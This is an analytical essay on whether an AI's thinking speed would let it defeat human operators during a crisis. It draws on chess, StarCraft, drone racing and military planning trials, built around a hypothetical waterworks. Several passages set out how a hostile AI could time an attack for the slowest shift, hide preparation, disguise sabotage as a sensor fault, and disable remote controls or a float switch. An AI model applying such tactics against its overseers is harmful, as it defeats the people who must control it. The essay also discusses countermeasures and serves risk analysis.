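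In a crisis, the side that knows more will be the one that has observations relevant to the next decision and can use them before the decision is due. An AI that has every log but knows little about the operators' plans could have less of the information it needs than a crew with one clear reading and a written plan the AI has not seen.

### Choosing the moment

An AI that thought at ordinary human speed but started planning 30 days before the crisis would have 720 hours to think. That is 48 times the 15 hours of thinking that a speed-up factor of 100 would provide during the operators' nine-minute response. Even a factor of 10,000 would provide only as much thinking as about two months of planning at human speed. An AI that had planned this far ahead would gain very little from speed during the crisis.

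The humans in *That Alien Message* do most of their planning before they can act. A million years pass before the senders show them how to reply, and the humans then carry out plans they made ages earlier. It all seems sudden to the senders.

Whoever chooses when a crisis begins also chooses which operators to face. Suppose a crew's response time averages nine minutes but varies over the week from six minutes to fourteen. If a pump fails by chance and leaves them ten minutes, they will usually respond in time. If an AI knows the pattern and can choose when the pump fails, it will choose a time when they need fourteen minutes, and they will respond too late. The average response time is therefore a poor guide to how the crew would handle a deliberate attack, even though it is a fair guide to how they would handle an accident.

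Waiting has disadvantages for the AI too. The operators might replace it, change the passwords or rebuild the pumps. Its plan also depends on predictions that become less accurate with time, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no amount of intelligence can recover information lost to chaos.

Preparation that goes beyond thinking also gives the operators more chances to notice. If an AI needs 20 preparatory steps, and the operators have a 5% chance of noticing each one, the chance that they miss all 20 is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If better monitoring raises the 5% to 10%, the chance that they miss all 20 falls to about 12%. This assumes the steps are independent and equally visible. An AI that could tell which steps people were likely to notice would do better than these figures suggest, and one that needed only two or three steps would do much better.

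Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work. If an AI prepares in advance, the time for intervention may last for weeks and end before the first alarm sounds. Operators who found the preparations in the second week could disconnect the system on a quiet morning, with extra staff at the pumps and the manager present.

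## Limits set by unpredictability and physical delay

An AI that plans a month ahead has plenty of time to think, but it has to predict a month of events and then wait for valves to open, deliveries to arrive and people to act. Critics of the speed argument say that faster thinking solves neither problem. They argue that some events are unpredictable to any mind, which limits how good a plan can be, and that physical work takes time however fast the AI thinks, which delays the effect of even a perfect plan.

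### Twelve bounces

Pinball shows how quickly prediction can fail. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) reduces the machine to three round posts on a flat, frictionless table. Each post has a radius of 2 cm, with 5 cm between any two. The player launches the ball among the posts and tries to keep it bouncing there as long as possible.

Suppose the ball starts a tenth of a millimetre to one side of its intended path.

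1. The post is curved, so the ball meets a slightly different part of it. There the surface faces a direction that differs by at least 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees.
2. The ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the error in its new direction is twice as large, 0.01 radians.
3. After travelling 50 mm to the next post, the ball is at least 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 mm off course.

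The error has grown fivefold, and each further bounce multiplies it by at least five. In twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, grows by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a post, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the post could miss it.

Better measurement extends the prediction only slightly. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely extends the prediction by about four bounces, because four bounces multiply an error by 625 and five multiply it by 3,125.

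| Error at the start | Roughly the size of | Bounce at which the error passes 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | A thick human hair | 4th |
| 0.0001 mm | A virus | 8th |
| 0.0000001 mm | An atom | 12th |

Heninger treats the atom as the final limit and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that nobody can know both the position and the speed of an object exactly. For an 80-gram steel ball, that principle would allow a starting position much more precise than an atom's width. The atoms in the surfaces of the ball and posts are probably the tighter limit. This correction makes little difference, because even a starting position a million times more precise would extend the prediction by only eight or nine bounces.

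Thinking faster would not improve the prediction. School geometry is enough to calculate the path, and a computer that does so a million times faster gets the same answer from the same measurements. Amodei accepts this for chaotic systems in general, where small errors keep multiplying. He expects even an incredibly powerful AI to predict them only slightly further ahead than people and computers do today.

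How much this matters in a crisis depends on how quickly the errors grow. At one metre per second, the ball makes its twelve bounces in about 0.6 seconds. Weather forecasts stay useful for about ten days. After that, according to AI Impacts, the simulations do worse than the historical averages for the place. A ten-minute crisis is far too short for chaos in the weather to matter. The water tank isn't chaotic, so if the AI misjudges the outflow by 1%, its estimate of how much water has drained will still be only 1% out after ten minutes.

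The people in the control room are harder to predict. AI Impacts reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and thinks chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. That would make people harder to manipulate. But it also says researchers have not settled how far chaos in neurons affects the whole brain. Even if chaos does affect the whole brain, an AI could still work with averages. For example, it might know that the shift manager usually answers the phone in under a minute, even if it can't predict when he will answer tonight.

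### Is intelligence worth less over long horizons?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman extend the point from physics to strategy. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it would have much advantage in planning years ahead. They argue that real events involve so many people and so much chance that even a brilliant forecaster soon reaches the planning horizon. Extra ability therefore helps most with questions that are neither easy nor hopeless.

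Weather forecasting is clear evidence that unpredictability limits planning. Better technology has greatly improved forecasts, but their accuracy still falls sharply as they extend further ahead, and heavy computation helps most with forecasts of days to weeks.

Barak and Edelman also cite a Swedish study that compared men's scores on the army's cognitive entrance tests with their later occupations. Doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 88% of men. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 above, higher than about 80%, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman write that if processing information well were the key to leadership, chief executives should come from the top 0.1%.

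The Swedish figures are much weaker evidence than the weather. They show who gets a job, which also depends on ambition, contacts and what clever people prefer to do, and they don't measure how much better a firm would do under a cleverer boss. Barak and Edelman reply that companies paying such salaries would already have hired cleverer people if it helped. However, in the same figures, the average score of a firm's head rises with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 at those with 25 to 249 and 0.85 at those with 250 or more. The heads of larger firms presumably have longer plans to make and more people to predict. All of these scores lie within the human range, so they can't show what a mind far outside it would achieve.

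Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that science also depends on long plans. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many companies plan only for the next quarter. Another reader observed that an AI needs only one long strategy that people can't match, so showing that most such strategies fail isn't enough.

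The essay is also dated. Its example of a recent language model is GPT-3, and it says that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) has had little success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason.

Barak and Edelman's other main point has held up better. They argue that an AI with long-term plans should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, and they imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. At the waterworks, a tool that checked the sensor and read the recent commands within seconds would cut the operators' response from nine minutes to about six, leaving them about four minutes to spare instead of one. But somebody would have to install the tool and learn to trust it before the crisis, and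 conferring with the manager would still take three minutes.

### Skilled players avoid the posts

Heninger himself raises one objection to the pinball argument. Some people are far better at pinball than others, which would be strange if the game were all chance. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. They score mostly from the predictable parts of the table and keep the ball away from the chaotic ones.

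Critics conclude that the twelve-bounce limit is a poor guide to how well anyone can play. A good player can keep a ball going for a very long time without predicting thirteen bounces off the posts. They also object that if chaos made planning useless, it would make human planning useless too, yet people run railways and land spacecraft.

An AI at the waterworks could likewise avoid depending on anything it couldn't predict. If it can't tell whether the manager will answer the phone, it can look for a plan that works either way. But that requirement rules out moves that would succeed in only one case, so unpredictability still limits the AI's choices.

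Controlling a system is also different from predicting it, because fast corrections can make up for poor predictions. A player who could correct the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce would keep the error below about half a millimetre. Without the corrections, the player would lose track of the ball by the fourth bounce. Fusion researchers use fast magnetic corrections to hold a turbulent plasma in place, although nobody can predict its motion in detail. A laboratory in Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors without predicting what its opponent will play. A high-speed camera records the opponent's hand as it takes shape, and the robot forms the winning shape almost at once.

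Frequent replanning helps in the same way against people. Suppose an AI predicts each of the operators' decisions correctly nine times in ten. A fixed plan that needs eight correct predictions in a row has a 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%, chance of working. If the AI can see each decision and plan again, a wrong guess may ruin only one move instead of the whole plan. The robot hand is the extreme case, since it waits until it can see the answer. In the earlier example of the two pump stations, an AI that could act quickly enough after the crew arrived wouldn't need to guess the result of their coin toss.

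These replies refute the claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. But they move the AI's advantage from foresight to quick reactions, which depend on sensors and machinery as well as thought. At the waterworks, the AI with a speed-up factor of 100 could complete only four corrections in ten minutes if each required closing the large valve, but 42 if each required changing a password.

The AI also keeps control only while it stays connected. If operators cut its sensor feed, it has to rely on its last predictions. Operators can use fast feedback too. The float in a toilet cistern shuts off the water at the right level without any model of the plumbing. A float switch that stopped the pumps when the tank ran low would work the same way. Better planning would not change how the switch responds, so the AI would have to bypass or disable it.

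### How far people are from the limit

Even where prediction has a limit, an AI may have plenty of room to do better than people, since it only has to predict more than its operators can. The existence of a limit doesn't settle how large that gap is, and critics of the speed argument have made specific claims about its size.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that there are few real tasks in which AI could leave people as far behind as it has in chess. They think people are already near the limit in at least two areas. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount tests in which a model persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to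 charity, since people often do that willingly.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, includes the claims about forecasting and persuasion among the predictions that it says have already proved false or soon will.

Even if both predictions were correct, the waterworks would be vulnerable, because the AI there doesn't need to forecast an election or persuade the shift manager to do something plainly against his interests. He already wants to avoid running the pumps by hand all night, so he would welcome a believable reason to wait two more minutes, and that delay would be enough for the operators to fail.

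The debate about long-range prediction is less relevant to a short crisis. Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game and trading shares as short-term tasks, and they expect AI to be strongest over horizons that are not too long. A ten-minute emergency is that kind of task. A reader can therefore accept their whole essay and still believe that an AI would out-plan its operators in the control room, at least if the operators had no AI tools. Their argument is stronger against an AI that must foresee years of politics or prepare a crisis far in advance.

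### Amdahl's law

The objection from physical delay applies to short crises as well as long ones. Computer engineers have a standard formula for it called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share *p* of a job's original time becomes *s* times faster, and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Consider a plan that takes ten hours, six for thinking and four for physical work. Here *p* is 0.6. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, then

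S = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.0006) ≈ 2.5.

The six hours of thinking shrink to about 22 seconds, but the plan still takes just over four hours. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only another 22 seconds. The table shows how the result changes when the ten-hour plan contains less physical work.

| Physical work in the ten-hour plan | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
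|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 hour | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 6 minutes | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

A further hundredfold increase in thinking speed makes the plan nearly ten times faster if it includes six minutes of physical work, but hardly helps if it includes four hours. Estimating how quickly an AI could carry out a plan therefore requires knowing how much physical work it involves, as well as the speed-up factor.

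The law assumes that the thinking and the physical work never overlap. If all the thinking could happen while the machinery moved, a person would finish the plan in six hours and the fast AI in four, so the AI would be only 1.5 times as fast. The law also assumes that both follow the same plan. Defenders of the speed argument reject this second assumption.

### Valves, power and parcels

The most immediate physical delays in a control room come from actuators, the devices that turn a command into movement. A computer can send a command in a thousandth of a second, but the motor may need two minutes to close the valve. Engineers often make large valves close slowly because suddenly stopping a long column of water sends a pressure wave along the pipe that can burst it.

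Energy also limits how fast physical work can be done. Raising 1,000 cubic metres of water by 30 metres takes at least 82 kilowatt-hours, so a 100-kilowatt pump would need 49 minutes even with no losses. Better planning might find a second pump or another source of water, but it can't reduce the energy the first pump needs to lift the water. The AI's own hardware is limited too, since it can't draw more power than its building's supply provides.

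Physical delay also gives the operators a chance to respond. The tank takes ten minutes to drain because the pumps and pipes limit the flow of water. If the AI could empty it in one second, no human could respond in time. A larger tank would give the operators more time, however fast the AI thought.

Making new equipment usually takes much longer than operating a valve. Kevin Kelly's essay *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008) quotes an enthusiast's scenario, much like Yudkowsky's, in which a new superhuman AI learns to design artificial proteins within hours and then waits two days for laboratories to deliver them. If the computing steps took eight hours in total, making them instantaneous would shorten the process from 56 hours to 48.

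### Thinking without experiments

Kelly objects mainly to "thinkism", his term for the idea that sufficiently clever thinking can solve any problem. He argues that nobody could learn how human cells age just by reading everything published about it and thinking. Scientists need experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. If the best physicists became 1,000 times smarter, they would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a machine to collide them. Simulations can run faster than the real thing, but someone has to check them against it.

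Protein folding, one of the problems in the scenario Kelly quotes, has since become a good test of his argument. The AI system AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes, while laboratories had often needed months or years to determine one. Its developers could train it only because experimenters had spent about fifty years collecting protein structures. Kelly was right that the experiments were necessary, but they didn't all have to be done after the AI was built. A system trained on good existing data can avoid much of the delay.

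In a crisis, the AI would experiment by trying things on the pumps and the operators to see what works. If it doesn't know how the operators respond to a false alarm, it can cause one and watch, but that takes minutes it may not have and might give it away. If the logs record fifty false alarms, it can read how the operators responded instead. Kelly's limit therefore applies most strongly when the emergency is unlike any in the AI's records.

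Amodei takes a position between Kelly's and that of the enthusiasts. He proposes five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, a shortage of data, the complexity of the problem, the limits that people impose, and the laws of physics. He rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that such limits would leave it with little to add. He expects intelligent systems to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces slow experiments on animals.

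Amodei's distinction between the short and the long run is useful for an argument about crises. A system with ten years might invent a faster valve, but in ten minutes it has to use the valves already in the pipes. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nobody can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get round most of these bottlenecks. That objection is strong over a decade but much weaker over ten minutes, because the AI would have to find a way round, put it into practice and see it work before time ran out.

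One of Amodei's five limits depends on the AI respecting laws and being unwilling to harm people to reach its goals. He notes that an AI without those scruples would be a different matter. The limit partly disappears in the situation that worries writers on AI risk, because a system that had turned on its operators would have no reason to wait for a permit or a safety review.

### Waiting for people

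A superhuman AI might still have to wait for people. If a plan needs someone to unlock a door, move a cable or sign for a parcel, it proceeds at that person's pace. The AI can write the request instantly, but it can't make the person read it sooner. It could ask many people at once and work with whoever answered first, but that would give more people a chance to become suspicious.

Narayanan and Kapoor give human pace a much larger role. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations have to change how they work before a new technology is of much use to them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further in dangerous work. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which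 did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

If AI takes decades to spread, that affects how many waterworks hand their pumps over to it, and so how many such crises are possible, but it doesn't slow an AI that already runs the pumps. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the idea of strict speed limits on AI progress. The disagreement matters a great deal for the overall danger, but very little for who would win a particular ten-minute crisis.

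Narayanan and Kapoor have a more direct answer for those ten minutes. They agree that people are slow, but say that speed is irrelevant to most tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge overall. This seems right for dangers engineers foresaw. A reactor's automatic shutdown only has to act when a measurement passes a set level, so it doesn't have to out-think anything. But an AI choosing its own moment would look for a failure that no tool covers, or would tamper with the measurement. A narrow tool therefore helps most when the AI can't change the tool's sensor or switch.

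*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and should. For example, if only a person can turn a valve, a more intelligent AI would still depend on someone to turn it.

### Plans with few slow steps

Defenders of the speed argument reply that a fast thinker would find a plan with fewer slow steps, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue about experiments. The AI would look mainly for digital actions, such as changing passwords, copying files, sending messages and moving money. Sumner's rewrite of Bun needed only digital actions, and AI agents have already broken into real computer networks.

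The reply is good, but it involves a large concession, that slow physical steps limit the AI and rule out any plan that contains too many of them. The best remaining plan may be worse than the one the AI would have chosen if valves and parcels moved as fast as it could think. How much harm it can do depends on what the computers within its reach control. However fast it thought, an AI that could only read the sensors could do very little to the water, while one with access to every pump in a region could do a great deal by digital means alone.

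Digital actions also take time. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a bank may hold a large payment until the next day. The people who run these systems can lengthen these delays when they think the extra safety is worth the inconvenience.

Digital and physical steps are most dangerous together, when the AI takes the fast ones and leaves the slow ones to its operators. Suppose it starts draining the tank, then takes a few seconds to disable the remote controls. The water keeps flowing out without further action by the AI. The operators reach a decision at minute eight, but their switch no longer works. The nearest hand-operated valve is a fifteen-minute drive away, so they reach it at minute 23. Even if they had decided as soon as they noticed the problem, at minute three, they would have arrived at minute 18, which would still have been too late.

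They could have shortened the drive by posting someone at the valve beforehand. They could also have fitted a valve with a spring that closes it when the power fails. Anyone who could reach its circuit breaker could then have stopped the water in the time the spring took to close the valve, whatever the AI had done to the passwords.

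## People against machines in games and planning trials

A machine can beat a person by acting faster or by planning better, and it is rarely clear from the score alone which advantage mattered. Experimenters can separate the two by changing the rules. When both sides act at the same time, acting quickly can make up for a poor plan. If they take turns instead, each side gets one move per turn however fast it is, so speed helps only by allowing more thinking before each move.

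### AlphaStar's fast clicks

In the computer game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight for control of a map. They don't take turns, and each sees only the areas near their own units. Professionals make more than 300 actions a minute, according to Scientific American, mostly clicks and key presses.

AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won all ten of its games against two professionals in December 2018. One of the professionals beat it in a live game in January 2019, in which AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as people do. DeepMind had first trained the program to imitate recorded human games, which was enough for it to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time (DeepMind, 2019). Many versions of the program then improved by playing one another.

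Critics argued that AlphaStar won because it could act faster than its human opponents. A comment under Young's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* summarises the case made by one critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen. On average, AlphaStar acted about as often as Serral, the fastest human player, but during a fight it could act two or three times as often. It would arrive with badly chosen units, attack uphill through a narrow pass, and still win, which, if the account is right, means it won despite having the worse plan.

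A blog comment is weak evidence, but AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* mostly agrees that superhuman speed and accuracy decided the matches. It warns that actions per minute are a crude measure, because a precise click in a battle matters more than a careless one elsewhere, and people use some of their actions to move the camera.

In October 2019, DeepMind then announced a new version that played under conditions professional players had approved (*AlphaStar*, 2019). It saw the game through the game's camera and had stricter limits on how often it could act. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that it also had to cope with network and computing delays, and that its peak rate of action was well below that of human players.

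Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* reports that this version reached the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in Europe, or roughly the top 135, but could not beat the very best. This shows that a program that clicked more slowly than its opponents could outplay nearly all of them. Comparing the two versions' results doesn't show how much fast clicking helped, because the later version also had to play all three of the game's races on any map, while the earlier one had played only one.

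Since AlphaStar, DeepMind has used recorded StarCraft games to test programs that learn without playing. Other researchers have put language models into real-time games, where the models' slow answers are a handicap.

### Giving up a knight

Quick hands hardly matter in chess, but an ordinary game against a modern engine measures very little because the person always loses. The engine can instead play at odds, starting without one of its pieces. The handicap that makes the games even measures the engine's advantage in planning.

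Most recent results come from Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs odds versions of it on his home computers. He isn't a neutral source, because he tunes these programs and publishes most of their results, but anyone can look up their games on the public website Lichess.

In chess time controls, 3'+2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. Over 40 moves, this averages 6.5 seconds a move, while 60'+30" averages two minutes a move.

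*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) sets out the rules for a match at the slower speed. Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played eight games against Leela, which started each game without one of its knights. The time control was 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, but Leela could examine only 20,000 positions per move, which took it about a second. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. Kaufman had raised Leela's limit to 30,000 positions after the first day.

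The day after the match, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine games with the same handicap, at three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. He drew one and lost eight. He was a much stronger player than Benjamin but had about an eighteenth as much time.

Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players, did only slightly better. He lost 14–2 at knight odds (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*) and 9.5–4.5 when Leela gave up a rook instead (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). The table counts a draw as half a point.

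| Leela gives up | Opponent | Time | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Benjamin | 60'+30" | 4.5 of 8 (56%) |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15'+10" | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | 3'+2" | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3'+2" | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Knight | Caruana | 3'+2" | 0.5 of 9 (6%) |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90'+30" | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3'+2" | 4.5 of 14 (32%) |
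| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3'+1" | 20 of 34 (59%) |
| Queen | Players above 3000 on Lichess | 1'+0" | 83 of 446 (19%) |

Liang's match in December 2024 allows a comparison of one player's results at different speeds. Besides the ten games in the table, he played four at other speeds and scored 2.5 points. Four games are weak evidence, and Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) includes an unofficial match in which Lenderman did badly even with half a minute a move.

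### What extra time is worth

The largest event that gave players a long time to think provides a better estimate. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes how 17 players rated from about 1900 to 2463 played Leela in November 2025. Leela started each game without one of its rooks. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and they could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed, the pace of a game lasting a few minutes, and still won 18 games, drew eight and lost five.

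Chess ratings use the Elo scale. A player who is *d* points stronger than an opponent can expect to score

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>),

which is 64% for 100 points, 76% for 200 and 97% for 600.

Leela performed at a rating of 2321 in Jerusalem. At the same handicap in blitz, mostly at 3'+2", it performed at 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, which is 588 points higher. Over 40 moves, the Jerusalem players had about 25 times as long to think as the blitz players. That is between four and five doublings, so each doubling of thinking time was worth around 125 points.

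Those are two different groups of people, and the Jerusalem group was young. Twelve of the 17 were between 12 and 23, an age at which players often improve faster than their ratings. If they were really 100 points stronger than their ratings, the gap would fall to 488, which is still very large. Leela moved at about the same speed in both settings, so the gap mostly reflects how much worse people play when they have to hurry.

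An extra second per move can matter when people play against a machine. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. At three minutes with no added time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. People usually needed more than 70 moves to beat Leela, so this gave them about 40% more time. Leela's performance was more than 100 points lower at the slower speed, although its opponents had also had practice by then. Only Xiong won the prize, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

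Leela wins these games by keeping the position complicated and avoiding exchanges until its opponent makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. The score measures how close a player's moves come to an engine's choices. Leela only has to reach positions in which mistakes are likely, without predicting which mistake a person will make. An AI facing hurried operators could use the same approach, which would avoid much of the objection that people are hard to predict.

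The five people who won did so by simplifying into endgames they knew how to win. The nearest equivalent at the waterworks is to put the pumps on manual before investigating.

### When more thinking makes a plan worse

The argument from speed assumes that more thinking gives better plans. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found a case where it didn't, by having the chess engine Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent and varying how many positions it examined before each move. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for the best replies as carefully as the engine does. The modified search examines the opponent's replies only up to a set limit, then stops correcting its estimate of what the opponent will play. The estimate therefore still includes the mistakes of a player who has not looked very far ahead.

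| Positions examined per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, modified search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Increasing the ordinary search from 800 positions to 20,000 made the results worse. Joshi explains that the engine then played more like the strongest normal engines, which are weaker at odds chess. When the search used a more realistic model of the opponent, the same increase helped a great deal.

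Joshi invented the modified search, and the result covers only one engine at one handicap. But it applies well to the control room. An AI that assumed flawless operators would reject the trick of making its attack look like a sensor fault, because it would expect them to see through it. Fifteen hours of extra thought could just make it more certain of the wrong conclusion. To benefit from thinking time against people, the AI also needs a good model of how they make mistakes, which it might get from the logs.

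### Drones and dogfights

Drone racing is almost purely a test of control. Pilots steer small aircraft through gates at high speed, using the view from an onboard camera. In 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won an event in Abu Dhabi, and ESA (2025) calls it the first autonomous drone to beat human champions at an international competition. According to UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race*, fourteen teams had qualified, and the Delft drone beat a leading human pilot in the final challenge.

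A human pilot won the next year. In January 2026, TII Racing's drone set the fastest autonomous lap, at about 12 seconds (DroneLife, *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance*, 2026). All the autonomous drones had to use the same very basic equipment (DroneDJ, *Humans vs. AI drones*, 2026). The South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat TII's drone in a best-of-nine final. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, describes him waiting for the drone to make a mistake and taking his chance when it did. TII published that article and had no reason to exaggerate its own defeat.

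A best-of-nine final is too short to settle which side is better, because a drone that wins 60% of single races would still lose such a final about 27% of the time. Together, the two years' results suggest that the best pilots and the best machines are closely matched under these rules, and that a machine's quick reactions don't help much if it occasionally crashes or misses a gate.

Air combat adds an opponent who is trying to mislead the pilot. In 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA staged simulated dogfights in which an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the AI the exact position of the other aircraft, and the AI made head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid for human pilots. The AI therefore had better information and fewer restraints, as well as faster reactions. In 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against an F-16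 flown by a human. Officials did not say who won. Safety pilots aboard the AI's aircraft could switch the software off but never did.

### Plans for an air battle

The US Air Force has tested planning under time pressure more directly in its DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), where software and military staff work on the same kinds of battle-management problems. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first trial, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025 where staff and software companies built prototype tools together.

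In the second trial, that August, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which works out to about 300 per problem.

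The 300 plans are more than anyone needs, and someone has to choose between them. The Air Force said the software was about as accurate as people in this trial. In one case, only 70% of its recommendations were valid, although a single change to the program would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, 90 of the 300 plans would be wrong. An officer who took 20 seconds to check each plan would need 100 minutes for one problem. An officer who skipped the checks might accept a bad plan because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the Air Force's enthusiastic press release with a more cautious official assessment.

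In the third trial, people and software had to produce complete courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own figures. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's options were workable.

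This is the strongest result in favour of the speed argument among these trials, because the software was both faster and better. But it compares the best software with typical people. A fairer test would compare the best software with the best people, or average software with average people. Nobody flew these plans against a real enemy. The Air Force also calls the software "up to 90% faster", which would mean about two minutes instead of less than one, so the times are probably approximate.

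The Air Force's team reported no hallucinations (invented facts) in the third trial. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors. Subtle errors are worse than obvious ones when people have a minute to approve a plan.

The operators could also use software like this. None of it is superhuman in general, and in the second trial the companies had only two weeks to develop theirs.

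### What games leave out

Both sides in a chess game know all the rules, and Leela can examine thousands of positions a second because those rules determine exactly what each move does. The AI at the waterworks has no such rules for the shift manager and would have to guess how he would respond to a misleading message.

Chess also fixes each side's resources, so Benjamin could not bring in extra pieces and Leela could not tamper with his before the match. In a real crisis, operators can bring in more people or equipment, and the AI can prepare in advance. Leaving these possibilities out of the game could therefore favour either side.

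Games also allow repeated practice. By December 2025, Leela's odds programs had played just over a million games on Lichess. Xiong credited his earlier practice against the full queen-odds version, and Kim knew the course in Abu Dhabi by heart. An AI that turned on its operators might get only one attempt, against people who had never faced such an attack.

Most importantly, a chess player may not switch off the opponent, whereas the crew at the waterworks would be doing their job if they did. After Kaufman raised Leela's search limit in January 2025, its only defeat in about 500 games was a forfeit when a Windows update restarted its computer.

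## Language models tested while the clock runs

In most tests of language models, nothing changes while the model thinks. A maths problem is the same after two minutes as after two seconds, so a model that reasons at length gains accuracy and loses nothing by the delay. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how 14 earlier benchmarks treat time. Only four keep the environment changing while the model works on its answer, and a fifth does so for some of its tasks.

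High scores on the other benchmarks are evidence that a model can find a good action, but not that it can find one in time. In the tests below, the world keeps running while the model generates its answer. If no answer is ready, the model's character usually continues its last action or stands still.

### Slowing down a StarCraft player

In an early trial in 2024, Lester Leong tested the language model GPT-3.5 on StarCraft II, the game AlphaStar had played. In the version Leong used, the model reads a text summary of the situation, reasons about it and queues a list of orders. This version's developers had paused the game while the model responded, and the model won about half its games against the fifth level of the built-in opponent. When Leong let the game keep running, the model won none. Leong then switched to the easiest opponent and added delays to the model's usual six seconds per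 response.

| Slow-down | Seconds per response | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 10 |
| 100% | 12 | 10 |
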